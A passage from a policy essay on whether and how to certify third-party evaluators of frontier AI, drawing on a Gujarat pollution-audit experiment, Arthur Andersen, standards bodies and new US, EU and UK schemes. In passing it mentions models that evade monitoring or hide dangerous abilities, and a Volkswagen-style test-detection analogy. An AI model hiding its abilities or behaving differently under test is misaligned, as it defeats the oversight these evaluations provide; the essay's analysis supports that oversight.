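These averages apply to borderline occupations. By extrapolating, Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing would add nothing to customers' valuation in occupations that no state licenses, but 50% in those that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, which is enough to make licensing worthwhile there. The whole analysis assumes that states that license an occupation are otherwise comparable to those that don't. It also leaves out harm to third parties, which is a main reason for wanting better AI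 evaluation.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) uses transaction data from a large online platform for home improvement. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence, and a separate consumer survey confirmed this. States with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers there gave no better reviews and were no more likely to use the platform again.

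This is fairly strong evidence that stricter rules don't make customers happier, but weaker evidence about safety, because a homeowner can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring catches fire ten years later. Studies of hidden harms can reach different results. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees (2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940 and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by several per cent.

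AI evaluation seems closer to midwifery than to home improvement in this respect, because the harm from a poor evaluation may come late and fall on people who never chose the evaluator. Evaluators also don't have thousands of customer reviews, and a top rating from a developer would not reassure anyone else.

In theory, professions also gain from regulation when it works as intended. *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, presents a model in which better information about who is skilled attracts more skilled workers and raises total welfare, but also raises those workers' wages. Skilled workers should therefore disclose their quality without being legally required to. In the model, a minimum standard reduces the supply of skill and lowers total welfare. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Regulating Charlatans Could Hurt Consumers* reports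 that van Binsbergen applies this warning to certification as well as licensing, because both can reduce competition. This model, too, leaves out the welfare of people outside the sector, but it gives some reason to expect good evaluators to seek a useful certificate voluntarily, and to be suspicious if they want a law requiring one.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A competent evaluator can still choose to do careless work, and some clients would prefer it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Plants there with high pollution potential had been required since 1996 to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year.

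The regulator certified the auditors and had to recertify each team every two years. A team needed four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two of them needed a year's experience in environmental management. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

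However, each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $500), but a proper audit, with three visits a year and laboratory analysis, would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. Careful auditors were being undercut, as in Akerlof's market for lemons, but here the buyers were often content with poor audits.

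The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For roughly half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangements in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, so the fee covered the work and did not depend on the result.
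- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

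Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

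The new arrangements reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The published figures also show how far the regulator could trust a report of compliance from auditors who all held the same certificate. At ordinary plants, about 56% of readings complied, but auditors reported about 85% as compliant. Even if auditors never mistook a compliant reading for a violation, a report of compliance was right at most 66% of the time. At plants in the new scheme, about 62% of readings complied and auditors reported about 67% as compliant, so a report of compliance could be right up to 92% of the time.

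Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the new scheme, though capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Plants had a reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator punished serious offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest reports would presumably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

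The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this incentive had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise that change separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A fixed fee is little use if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and back-checks are a weak threat if leniency gets an auditor rehired. Some dishonesty survived even in the new scheme, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

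The certificate may have helped a little, because auditors could lose it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that better-paid auditors who faced a real chance of being caught had more reason to fear decertification. But the rules already allowed decertification, and that had not stopped false reports while hardly anyone checked them. A harder entry examination would not have stopped them either.

The regulator's leadership approved similar rules in 2012, and they took effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and had supported the research. The rules included random allocation, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors.

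### Arthur Andersen and the overseer that followed

Expensive auditors have failed in a similar way. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and its American auditors held CPA licences. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts, going back to 1997, that Enron later had to correct.

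Andersen had the competence it needed, and at least one person there had seen some of the problems. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to several of Enron's transactions. After Enron complained about him, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It gave up auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm was left. Enron's fees had been under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose the client, but the Houston partners who depended on the account had much more to lose.

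Before 2002, the large American audit firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave its rival Andersen a clean report at about the time Enron, an Andersen client, collapsed. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The PCAOB decides who may audit public companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the rest at least every three years. The Act also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and it moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors.

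Congress added back-checks like those in the Gujarat experiment but still let clients choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that the Act did not require it. They also wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Bond issuers also commonly pay for their own credit ratings.

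Examinations have done little to ensure honesty since then either. In 2022 the SEC fined Ernst & Young, another large audit firm, $100 million, partly because some of its auditors had cheated on the ethics section of their CPA exams.

### What AI evaluators depend on

AI evaluators have even fewer clients than Gujarat's pollution auditors. A Gujarat team with the maximum of 15 plants lost a fifteenth of its work if one of them hired another auditor. An evaluator that worked equally for all six companies in the White House agreement would lose a sixth of its work if it offended one of them, and more if the others heard about it and stopped hiring the evaluator too.

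Developers also control access to their models, which evaluators may need more than money. Even an unpaid evaluator, as METR was with Claude Opus 5.5, can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator that accepts no payment could therefore still have a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

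This doesn't show that METR or anyone else has softened a finding. METR has publicly faulted one of Anthropic's risk reports and disclosed the company's heavy redactions in a later study, and Anthropic continued to give it access. That record is encouraging, but METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and a developer might find it embarrassing to drop. A new firm with salaries to pay and one large client would be under more pressure. Even a good public record is also incomplete, because readers can't see unpublished findings.

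An evaluator that takes no money from developers needs it from someone else, such as the few effective altruism funders Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to. Such donors have no obvious reason to want false reassurance, so their influence would differ from a polluting plant's. But they may prefer groups that look for the harms they already worry about. If the same donors also paid for the training courses and the examination, their view of which harms matter could become part of the definition of competence, even if nobody told an evaluator what to report.

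People also move between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, both used to work at OpenAI. Such experience is useful because former employees know which records exist and which questions a company would rather avoid. Moves in the other direction are more worrying. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer, probably at a much higher salary, has a personal reason not to annoy it, even if her employer takes no money from the company. At Andersen, too, individuals faced much more pressure than the firm's total revenue would suggest.

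Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Waiting periods would make it harder to recruit evaluators in such a small field, because some good researchers would decline the work if no developer could hire them for two years afterwards.

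Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 15 professionals and experts, concluded that certification would not be a "silver bullet". They found support for certifying people who do this work but disagreement about who should certify them. They also recommend that standards, certification and training show how assurance serves clients' business priorities as well as accountability. This makes sense for a service that companies buy voluntarily, but Gujarat's auditors served their clients' business priorities by underreporting pollution.

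Gujarat's arrangements would transfer only partly to AI. Central payment looks the easiest to copy, since a few rich developers could pay into a common fund that hired the evaluators. Random assignment needs interchangeable evaluators, and at present a developer that wanted its biological safeguards tested might have only two or three credible candidates. The developer would also have to show its secrets to an organisation it had not chosen, and accrediting evaluators for security could help here.

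Back-checks would work for some AI tests. If a second evaluator ran the same 200 questions on the same model with the same settings, a large difference in scores would suggest an error or misconduct. In Gujarat, the second reading was a fair test of the first because the auditor and the engineering college used the same technology and standard procedures. But two honest AI evaluators who asked whether a model was hiding its abilities could easily disagree because they had used different methods. If their pay depended on matching the back-check, evaluators who shared the back-checkers' methods would earn the bonus, and the others would have a financial reason to adopt those methods.

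## The private bodies competing to write the standard

Examinations push evaluators towards somebody's preferred method, as does tying their pay to back-checks. Several private bodies hope to supply the method, the examination or both. They come from privacy, accountancy, product certification, AI research and AI companies, and they differ on what a good evaluator should know.

### What practitioners want

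The most direct evidence of what practitioners want comes from *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including auditors, model evaluators, members of standards bodies and people who ran training or certification. Nearly all wanted some form of accreditation or certification. Many suggested that their own organisation should run it, and some thought theirs should lead the writing of standards.

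The near-unanimity should carry somewhat less weight because several interviewees stood to earn money from certification, and evaluators with nothing to sell might have been less keen. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees had "potentially misaligned incentives". Even so, someone who has spent years building a course for auditors probably does believe that it is the best one available.

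Interviewees agreed more readily on what assessors should know than on how to describe the work. They named technical skill, law and policy, and risk management, and they preferred teams because they doubted that one person would have all three in depth. When describing the work, people from financial services insisted that "audit" has a precise regulatory meaning, while others used the word loosely because clients understood it.

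The interviews also produced three warnings about credentials. First, a client who can't judge an evaluator may not be able to judge a certificate either, in which case certification only moves the lemons problem from evaluators to certificates. One interviewee with a stake in certification said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart.

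Second, certificates may become outdated quickly. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If so, someone who qualified by testing chatbots would have to learn mostly new methods to test agents, even though their certificate might still be valid.

The third warning is that experienced evaluators have little reason to apply. If they stay away, the certificate could come to signal inexperience, and a buyer who insisted on certified staff would turn away the people with the most practice. Clinical ethics had only a mild form of this problem, because the first HEC-C candidates were mostly experienced volunteers. An AI certificate might at first attract mostly newcomers, who need the credential, because the best-known evaluators already have more offers of work than they can accept.

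### Trainers and auditors' associations

Several organisations already certify individuals. BABL AI, an audit firm, and ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts audit criteria with volunteers, each train and certify AI auditors. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) offers training and is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise courses. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) built its AI governance certificate on its experience training data protection officers. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers an AI audit credential to people who already hold an audit qualification, such as its own or a CPA licence.

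These programmes mostly concern AI systems in ordinary use, where the main worries are bias, privacy and breaking the law. They also differ in whom they train. Groves and colleagues cite the IAPP's certificate as one designed for people who manage risks inside a company, rather than for outsiders who check the company's claims. Someone who holds it might manage a bank's AI risks well without knowing how to test whether a model evades monitoring.

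Shea Brown, the chief of BABL AI, has made the most detailed case for building on an existing profession. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that the AI field is wasting time by reinventing rules on independence, evidence and reporting. Auditors already have such rules in ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than past financial information. Under this standard, an independent practitioner compares a claim with criteria that must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and then gives an opinion. For example, an auditor can't examine whether a hiring system "is fair", but can examine whether it selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance.

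ISAE 3000 also distinguishes two levels of assurance. A practitioner giving "reasonable" assurance offers an opinion that the claim holds up, while one giving "limited" assurance reports only whether anything suggested that it was wrong. This distinction would be useful for frontier AI, where a week of black-box testing might justify limited assurance but hardly reasonable assurance.

BABL AI took part in a campaign to persuade the European Commission to base its audits of large online platforms on ISAE 3000, and the Commission did so. Brown regards this as a vindication but says the audits exposed a serious gap. Auditors could check whether a platform had followed its procedures, but they had few accepted criteria for judging how its algorithms behaved, so each audit firm wrote its own. Brown also admits that nobody has settled how many outputs an auditor should sample from a model that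 answers differently each time.

Brown's argument for borrowing the accountants' rules on independence and reporting is good, but it gives weaker support for letting accountants, or auditors trained like them, decide whether a model is dangerous. Brown partly accepts this, and notes that the firms best at testing AI often lack training in assurance, and vice versa.

### Accountants and their new partner

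The accountants' professional bodies are less reserved. In the press release *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (CPA Canada, 2025), CPA Canada and the AICPA described accountants as "uniquely positioned" to close the gap in public trust. The AICPA claimed a more modest role for accountants in its later offering with AIUC, which leaves the technical testing of AI agents to AIUC's standard, AIUC-1.

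AIUC has an unusual number of roles. According to Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, AIUC sells certification, auditing and insurance, and its founders include people from Anthropic. It developed the AIUC-1 standard with the law firm Orrick and two security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE. AIUC also accredits the auditors who test against the standard. A consortium of corporate security leaders helps shape the standard. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, announced that it was joining the consortium after one of its own AI systems had gained the certificate. The consortium had more than 250 members by then.

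This arrangement gives one company a lot of influence, but the insurance may help. If AIUC certifies an agent that then leaks a client's data, AIUC could have to pay, which gives it an incentive to prefer strict tests. Gujarat's pollution auditors never had that incentive. However, it applies only to insured losses. AIUC-1 covers the security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses buy, and a company's security chief would naturally worry far more about a data leak than about a stranger trying to make a pathogen. AIUC does at least update the standard every quarter, according to the audit firm Sensiba.

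### The system behind ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk processes and documents. A certification body examines the organisation and decides whether it conforms. A national accreditor checks that the certification body is competent, using a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The American accreditor, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for this work in September 2024. About a year later, seven certification bodies, including Schellman and BSI, were close to finishing the process with the British accreditor, UKAS, and 12 more were behind them.

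The separation of roles is an advantage over AIUC's arrangement, because the firm that judges a company neither wrote the standard nor accredits itself. But the separation isn't complete. UKAS promised that the certification bodies it selected would work with it to "shape" how it applied accreditation to AI. That is understandable for a new subject, but it let early entrants help set the terms for later ones.

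Several practitioners in *Going pro?* thought the standard was too weak. Its criteria often require only that a process exists, so an auditor may not have to judge whether the process is any good. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some criteria with trivial or enormous effort, and that a standard wasn't much use "if I could build a Walmart between the two". Others found the standard so general that two assessors in the same industry could interpret it differently.

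Brown defends ISO/IEC 42001 on the grounds that it can show whether a company has a system for managing risk, which is a separate question from how its models behave. A company with excellent paperwork may still use a hiring model that discriminates. This defence is fair, but it gives little assurance to a buyer of frontier AI, because a developer could earn the certificate without anybody testing whether its model can help carry out a cyberattack.

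### The developers' own guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members use outside assessors and lists three jobs for them. Assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning those that came close to a danger threshold. They can test a safety claim using different methods. They can also provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology.

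In all three, the developer remains in charge. The Forum presents outside assessment as a complement to internal work, and developers may arrange it at the times and depths they find most informative. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". It even allows the developer's own staff to do some of the independent testing, if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. The Forum describes this as current practice and doesn't prescribe it as a standard, but a committee looking for existing practice to write down could readily use this version.

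OpenAI is more open about wanting to influence standards. It hopes that the recommendations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) will inform national and international rules for evaluating frontier AI. Much of the playbook concerns the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. A model in a poor harness can fail at a task it would complete in a better one. OpenAI therefore wants reports to state what claim a test was meant to support, which harness and budget the evaluator used, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and faulty questions.

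This is good advice, and most schools of evaluation could accept it. OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding software. This is sensible, because users will probably run the models that way, and testing them in a weaker setup would underestimate them. OpenAI's suggestion to use Codex's open-source version as a fixed harness for comparing different companies' models is harder to accept as neutral. OpenAI presumably trains its models to work well in Codex, and a rival's model might do worse there than in the software its own developer built for it. OpenAI concedes that a separate harness for each system and task would be ideal, but considers this impractical.

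The playbook also leaves out one of the field's main disputes, which is how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's tendencies. This exclusion appears in a footnote. OpenAI's reason is that nobody yet understands how the choice of harness affects such tests. An exam based on the playbook would still test candidates heavily on drawing out capabilities and very little on loss of control.

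OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which launched in June 2026 to turn general standards into criteria that assessors can apply. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for shared software projects, hosts it. Nemko Digital, part of a certification company that belongs to Appia, lists 13 founding members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Siemens and the insurer Armilla AI. The members write the specifications. The list includes builders and buyers of AI as well as firms that assess or insure it, so no single trade dominates, but it includes no university, consumer group or non-profit evaluator. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it also takes part in the international committee responsible for ISO/IEC's AI standards, a US government consortium and several other standards bodies.

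Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complaining that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Her objection would still partly apply if developers' guidance became the standard, because outsiders would do the grading but the companies would have written much of the test.

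### Evaluators who don't want to be auditors

METR is an exception to the pattern of organisations asking to run the field. In an older statement, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots rather than audits. METR put the science of evaluation first and hoped to design methods that governments, developers or other evaluators could use. It thought it could succeed without becoming an auditor.

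The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded, also promotes frontier audits but does not offer to carry them out. Groups like these tend to care most about catastrophic risks and about what developers do inside their companies. They would want a certified evaluator to be a good researcher with deep access to the model, which is quite different from being a good auditor of documents.

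| Contender | Who decides what counts | Main sources of money | What a qualified assessor would mainly need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers and associations | Each body for itself | Fees for courses, examinations, membership or audits | That body's course, or a background in audit or privacy |
| Accountants | Their professional bodies | Members and audit clients | Skill with evidence, and proof of independence |
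| AIUC | AIUC, advised by corporate security leaders | Certification, audits and insurance | Experience of testing security and controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee, then national accreditors | Companies pay certifiers, who pay accreditors | Experience of auditing management processes |
| Frontier developers | The developers | The developers | Testing skill, specialist knowledge and tight security |
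| Non-profit evaluators | The evaluators | Mostly donations | Research skill and deep access |

### Competing for jurisdiction

In almost every row, the qualification resembles the people who proposed it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott offered an explanation in *The System of Professions* (1988). He argued that occupations compete for "jurisdiction", the recognised right to control a kind of work. They use their abstract knowledge to redescribe a problem as one they treat, then press the claim in the workplace, before the public and in law. His longest example is people's personal troubles, which clergymen, neurologists and psychiatrists each described in their own terms.

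Each profession sees a frontier model differently. An accountant sees a developer's claim that needs evidence, a security firm sees controls that may fail, a privacy professional sees a system that may break the law, and METR sees an unanswered scientific question. All of these descriptions are true, but each implies a different examination, and the people who propose it would probably do well on it.

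Abbott also expected occupations to rush into new work that nobody controls. In July 2026, after Illinois had passed a law requiring audits of AI developers, the accountants' trade publication CPA Practice Advisor ran a column describing the required auditors as "a profession that does not exist" (*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, 2026). By December, the AICPA and its partner body CIMA had appointed Amy Pawlicki to coordinate their work on AI (*AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

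Such contests don't always end with one winner. Abbott described several other settlements. Occupations can divide the labour, as the AICPA and AIUC have done, or one can work under another, as nurses traditionally did under doctors. The Frontier Model Forum's account of outside assessors comes close to the second arrangement. An occupation can also control the ideas while others do the work. METR doesn't want to be an auditor, but it could end up deciding what auditors do because it wants to design methods for everyone else.

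Two audit firms published articles in November 2026 that offer a small test of the theory. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, asked for minimum qualifications for assessors, clear methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality. She pointed out that the assurance profession had spent decades developing such standards. A note above her article disclosed that Schellman is an accounting firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai also praised the AICPA and AIUC offering as a promising step, and Schellman was AIUC-1's first accredited auditor. In Federal News Network, A-LIGN, which sells audits to technology companies, also asked for rules for auditors.

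Both firms asked for rules they could probably meet, as Abbott's theory predicts. But someone with no financial interest might well have asked for the same rules, since Gujarat shows what happens when nobody enforces independence. Desai also made points that don't obviously help Schellman. She conceded the limits of an assurance background, wanted standards that smaller developers could afford, and thought a firm that had helped design a company's controls should face scrutiny if it then assessed them.

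A practical examination would test the theory better. Suppose candidates had a week to find out whether a model was hiding a dangerous ability, and most accountants failed while most model testers passed. If the audit firms still supported the examination, their interest in quality would be hard to doubt. Model testers could be judged the same way, by whether they supported an examination on independence and evidence that most of them failed. METR's statement is some evidence of good faith because METR gave up a title that other groups want, though it did so before governments and companies had promised auditors so much work.

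### How industry could influence the committee

Research on AI policy suggests several ways private interests could affect a standard. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Experts identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, information management in 9, and influence through status and through the media in 7 each. These counts show which channels experts worry about, but not how much influence companies gained through them.

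The study concerned government policy, but most of the channels have an equivalent in writing standards. Agenda-setting is probably the most important, because it happens before anyone votes. If a committee started from OpenAI's playbook, it would inherit three types of claim (what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how it compares with others), and someone would have to argue for adding misalignment. If it started from ISO/IEC 42001, it would inherit a list of management processes that wouldn't include testing the model unless someone argued for it.

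AI companies also know more about their models than outside evaluators do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when its harness compressed earlier work to keep the useful parts in memory. An outside evaluator might not have discovered this, and OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models. The guidance is valuable, but a committee that relied on it would struggle to notice anything the company left out.

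Status influences standards less visibly. Former employees of leading AI companies founded AIUC, METR and AVERI, and they have experience that few other people have. A committee may therefore defer to them even on questions where a public health specialist knows just as much, such as which harms matter most. This can happen without anyone having improper motives, and the result is closer to entrenchment than to capture.

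Audit firms, like developers, advocate for particular standards. BABL AI campaigned in Brussels for a framework that it knew well and that Brown sincerely thinks is the right one. The European Commission may have made a good choice, but the campaign shows that a small audit firm can help persuade a regulator to adopt its preferred standard.

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the European committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. It found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. That majority doesn't prove that companies wrote the standards to suit themselves, since their engineers may disagree with one another and standards committees usually work by consensus. But meetings take a lot of time, and a company can pay someone to attend all of them, while most charities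 and universities can't.

### Why insiders still have to help

Practitioners know things that a committee of outsiders would get wrong. One auditor in *Going pro?* cited the three-point seatbelt, which a Volvo engineer designed in 1959. Volvo crash-tested it, published the evidence and gave up its patent rights, and laws requiring seatbelts came later. Groves and colleagues conclude that AI standards should grow out of tested practice, and they warn that rules written without practitioners may be unworkable.

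Expertise in the car industry has also been used against the public. Volkswagen's engineers understood emissions testing extremely well, and the company fitted its diesel cars with software that detected a test and made the engine run cleaner during it. Volvo's expertise served the public partly because other people could crash a car and see whether the seat belt worked, whereas outsiders took years to discover what Volkswagen had done.

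The limit on how much text a model can process during a test shows both why AI evaluation needs insiders and where their authority should stop. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's limit on simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at 100 million. A committee that had never run such tests might choose 10 million tokens and seriously underestimate the model.

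The same results don't show which budget the standard should require, because that depends on how much money an attacker would spend and how much risk the public should accept. A low budget makes a model look safer, and a very high one may exceed what any real attacker would spend. Evaluators can explain what happens at each budget, but a police cybercrime unit may know more about attackers' resources, and a developer whose release depends on the answer shouldn't have the deciding vote.

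## What governments have enacted or proposed

A private standard becomes much harder to avoid once a government adopts it. So far, governments differ widely in how tightly they control who may evaluate AI. The table lists their schemes from most to least open to new evaluators.

| Scheme | Who sets the criteria | What they apply to | Who is shut out | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each developer | Whatever the developer chooses | Nobody by rule | No approval to lose |
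| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, by pointing to accepted audit practice | The audit and its report | Nobody by licence or register | No approval to lose |
| EU code of practice | The code, as developers apply it | The evaluator's expertise and security | Evaluators the developer thinks unqualified | The developer chooses someone else |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | The evaluator and its methods | Nobody, since others can still audit | The agency suspends or ends the designation |
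| California AB 1405 | The legislature and the same agency | The auditor's disclosures and conduct | Unregistered people, from certain audits | Removal after notice and a chance to put things right |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A federal official | The organisation, its staff and its whole plan | Unlicensed organisations, from the required assessments | Compulsory revocation on any of several findings |

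### Audits open to any auditor

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December the companies agreed on target dates with the White House's AI task force. By 31 December each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

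The auditors will therefore start up to a month before they have standards to audit against, and each company will write its own. An auditor hired in December could usefully comment on a draft, but would then be in a weaker position to criticise the final version. Desai complained that the Accord does not define who is qualified. As a result, it excludes only the evaluators whom no developer wants to hire, who may include some of the most critical ones.

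Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires developers of large models to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on a California bill, summarises the Illinois requirements for auditors. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Their reports must describe whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The reports must also list the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign them. The summary mentions no licence, examination or register for auditors.

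American accountants use the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" for the AICPA's rules on financial audits, and frontier AI has no equivalent. If a court read the phrase in the accountants' sense, the law would favour CPA firms without naming them. The legislature probably meant something looser, because it added "best practices" and because rules for financial audits would be of little use in auditing an AI developer.

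Illinois mainly asks auditors to check compliance, so it could require audits before anyone had agreed who was competent to do them. Suppose a developer's published safety framework promises to test every new model with 200 biology questions. A compliance auditor has to find out whether the developer did so, and a good auditor who knows little about AI could probably do that with some technical help. Judging whether 200 questions are enough to detect a dangerous model is much harder, and evaluators disagree about it. A clean report would therefore show only that the developer had kept its promises, which might have been weak.

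California's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations wanted to settle auditors' qualifications first. In a letter that the committee quoted, they opposed another California bill and called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified, bound by confidentiality and subject to real consequences for misconduct. Each request is reasonable, but together they could postpone audits indefinitely, because few people will train for a profession that has no clients. Illinois has given would-be auditors about eighteen months to prepare for work they know is coming.

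### Voluntary recognition in Europe and Singapore

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign it agree, with some exceptions, to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for "systemic" risks, the code's term for the most serious large-scale harms. To qualify, evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to keep the developer's information confidential. They do not need a certificate, so a new group can qualify through its staff's experience.

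The developer applies these criteria itself. If it looks for a qualified evaluator early enough and finds none, it can proceed without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives a developer that wants to avoid outside testing a reason to interpret "qualified" strictly.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, put certifying individual professionals ahead of accrediting firms. It also proposed a consortium, which followed in 2026, to work on foundations such as a code of ethics and a description of the skills assurance professionals need. One advantage of this order is that people from rival schools of thought could agree on much of a code of ethics now, whereas an accreditor needs a technical standard to check firms against.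 A list of skills is riskier, because it could easily become the outline of an examination, as the HEC-C's survey of tasks did.

Singapore has a voluntary scheme for accrediting AI testers. Accreditation suits tests that two laboratories can repeat and compare. It would be harder to accredit testers to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, since nobody has a standard procedure for that. If buyers come to prefer accredited testers, they may buy more of the tests that are easy to accredit.

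None of these schemes legally prevents anyone from evaluating AI. Their influence will depend on whether developers, buyers or later laws start to require evaluations by the people and firms these schemes recognise.

### California's designated verifiers

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary state designation for evaluators. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor becomes an independent verification organisation (IVO). Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea of IVOs, sponsored the bill.

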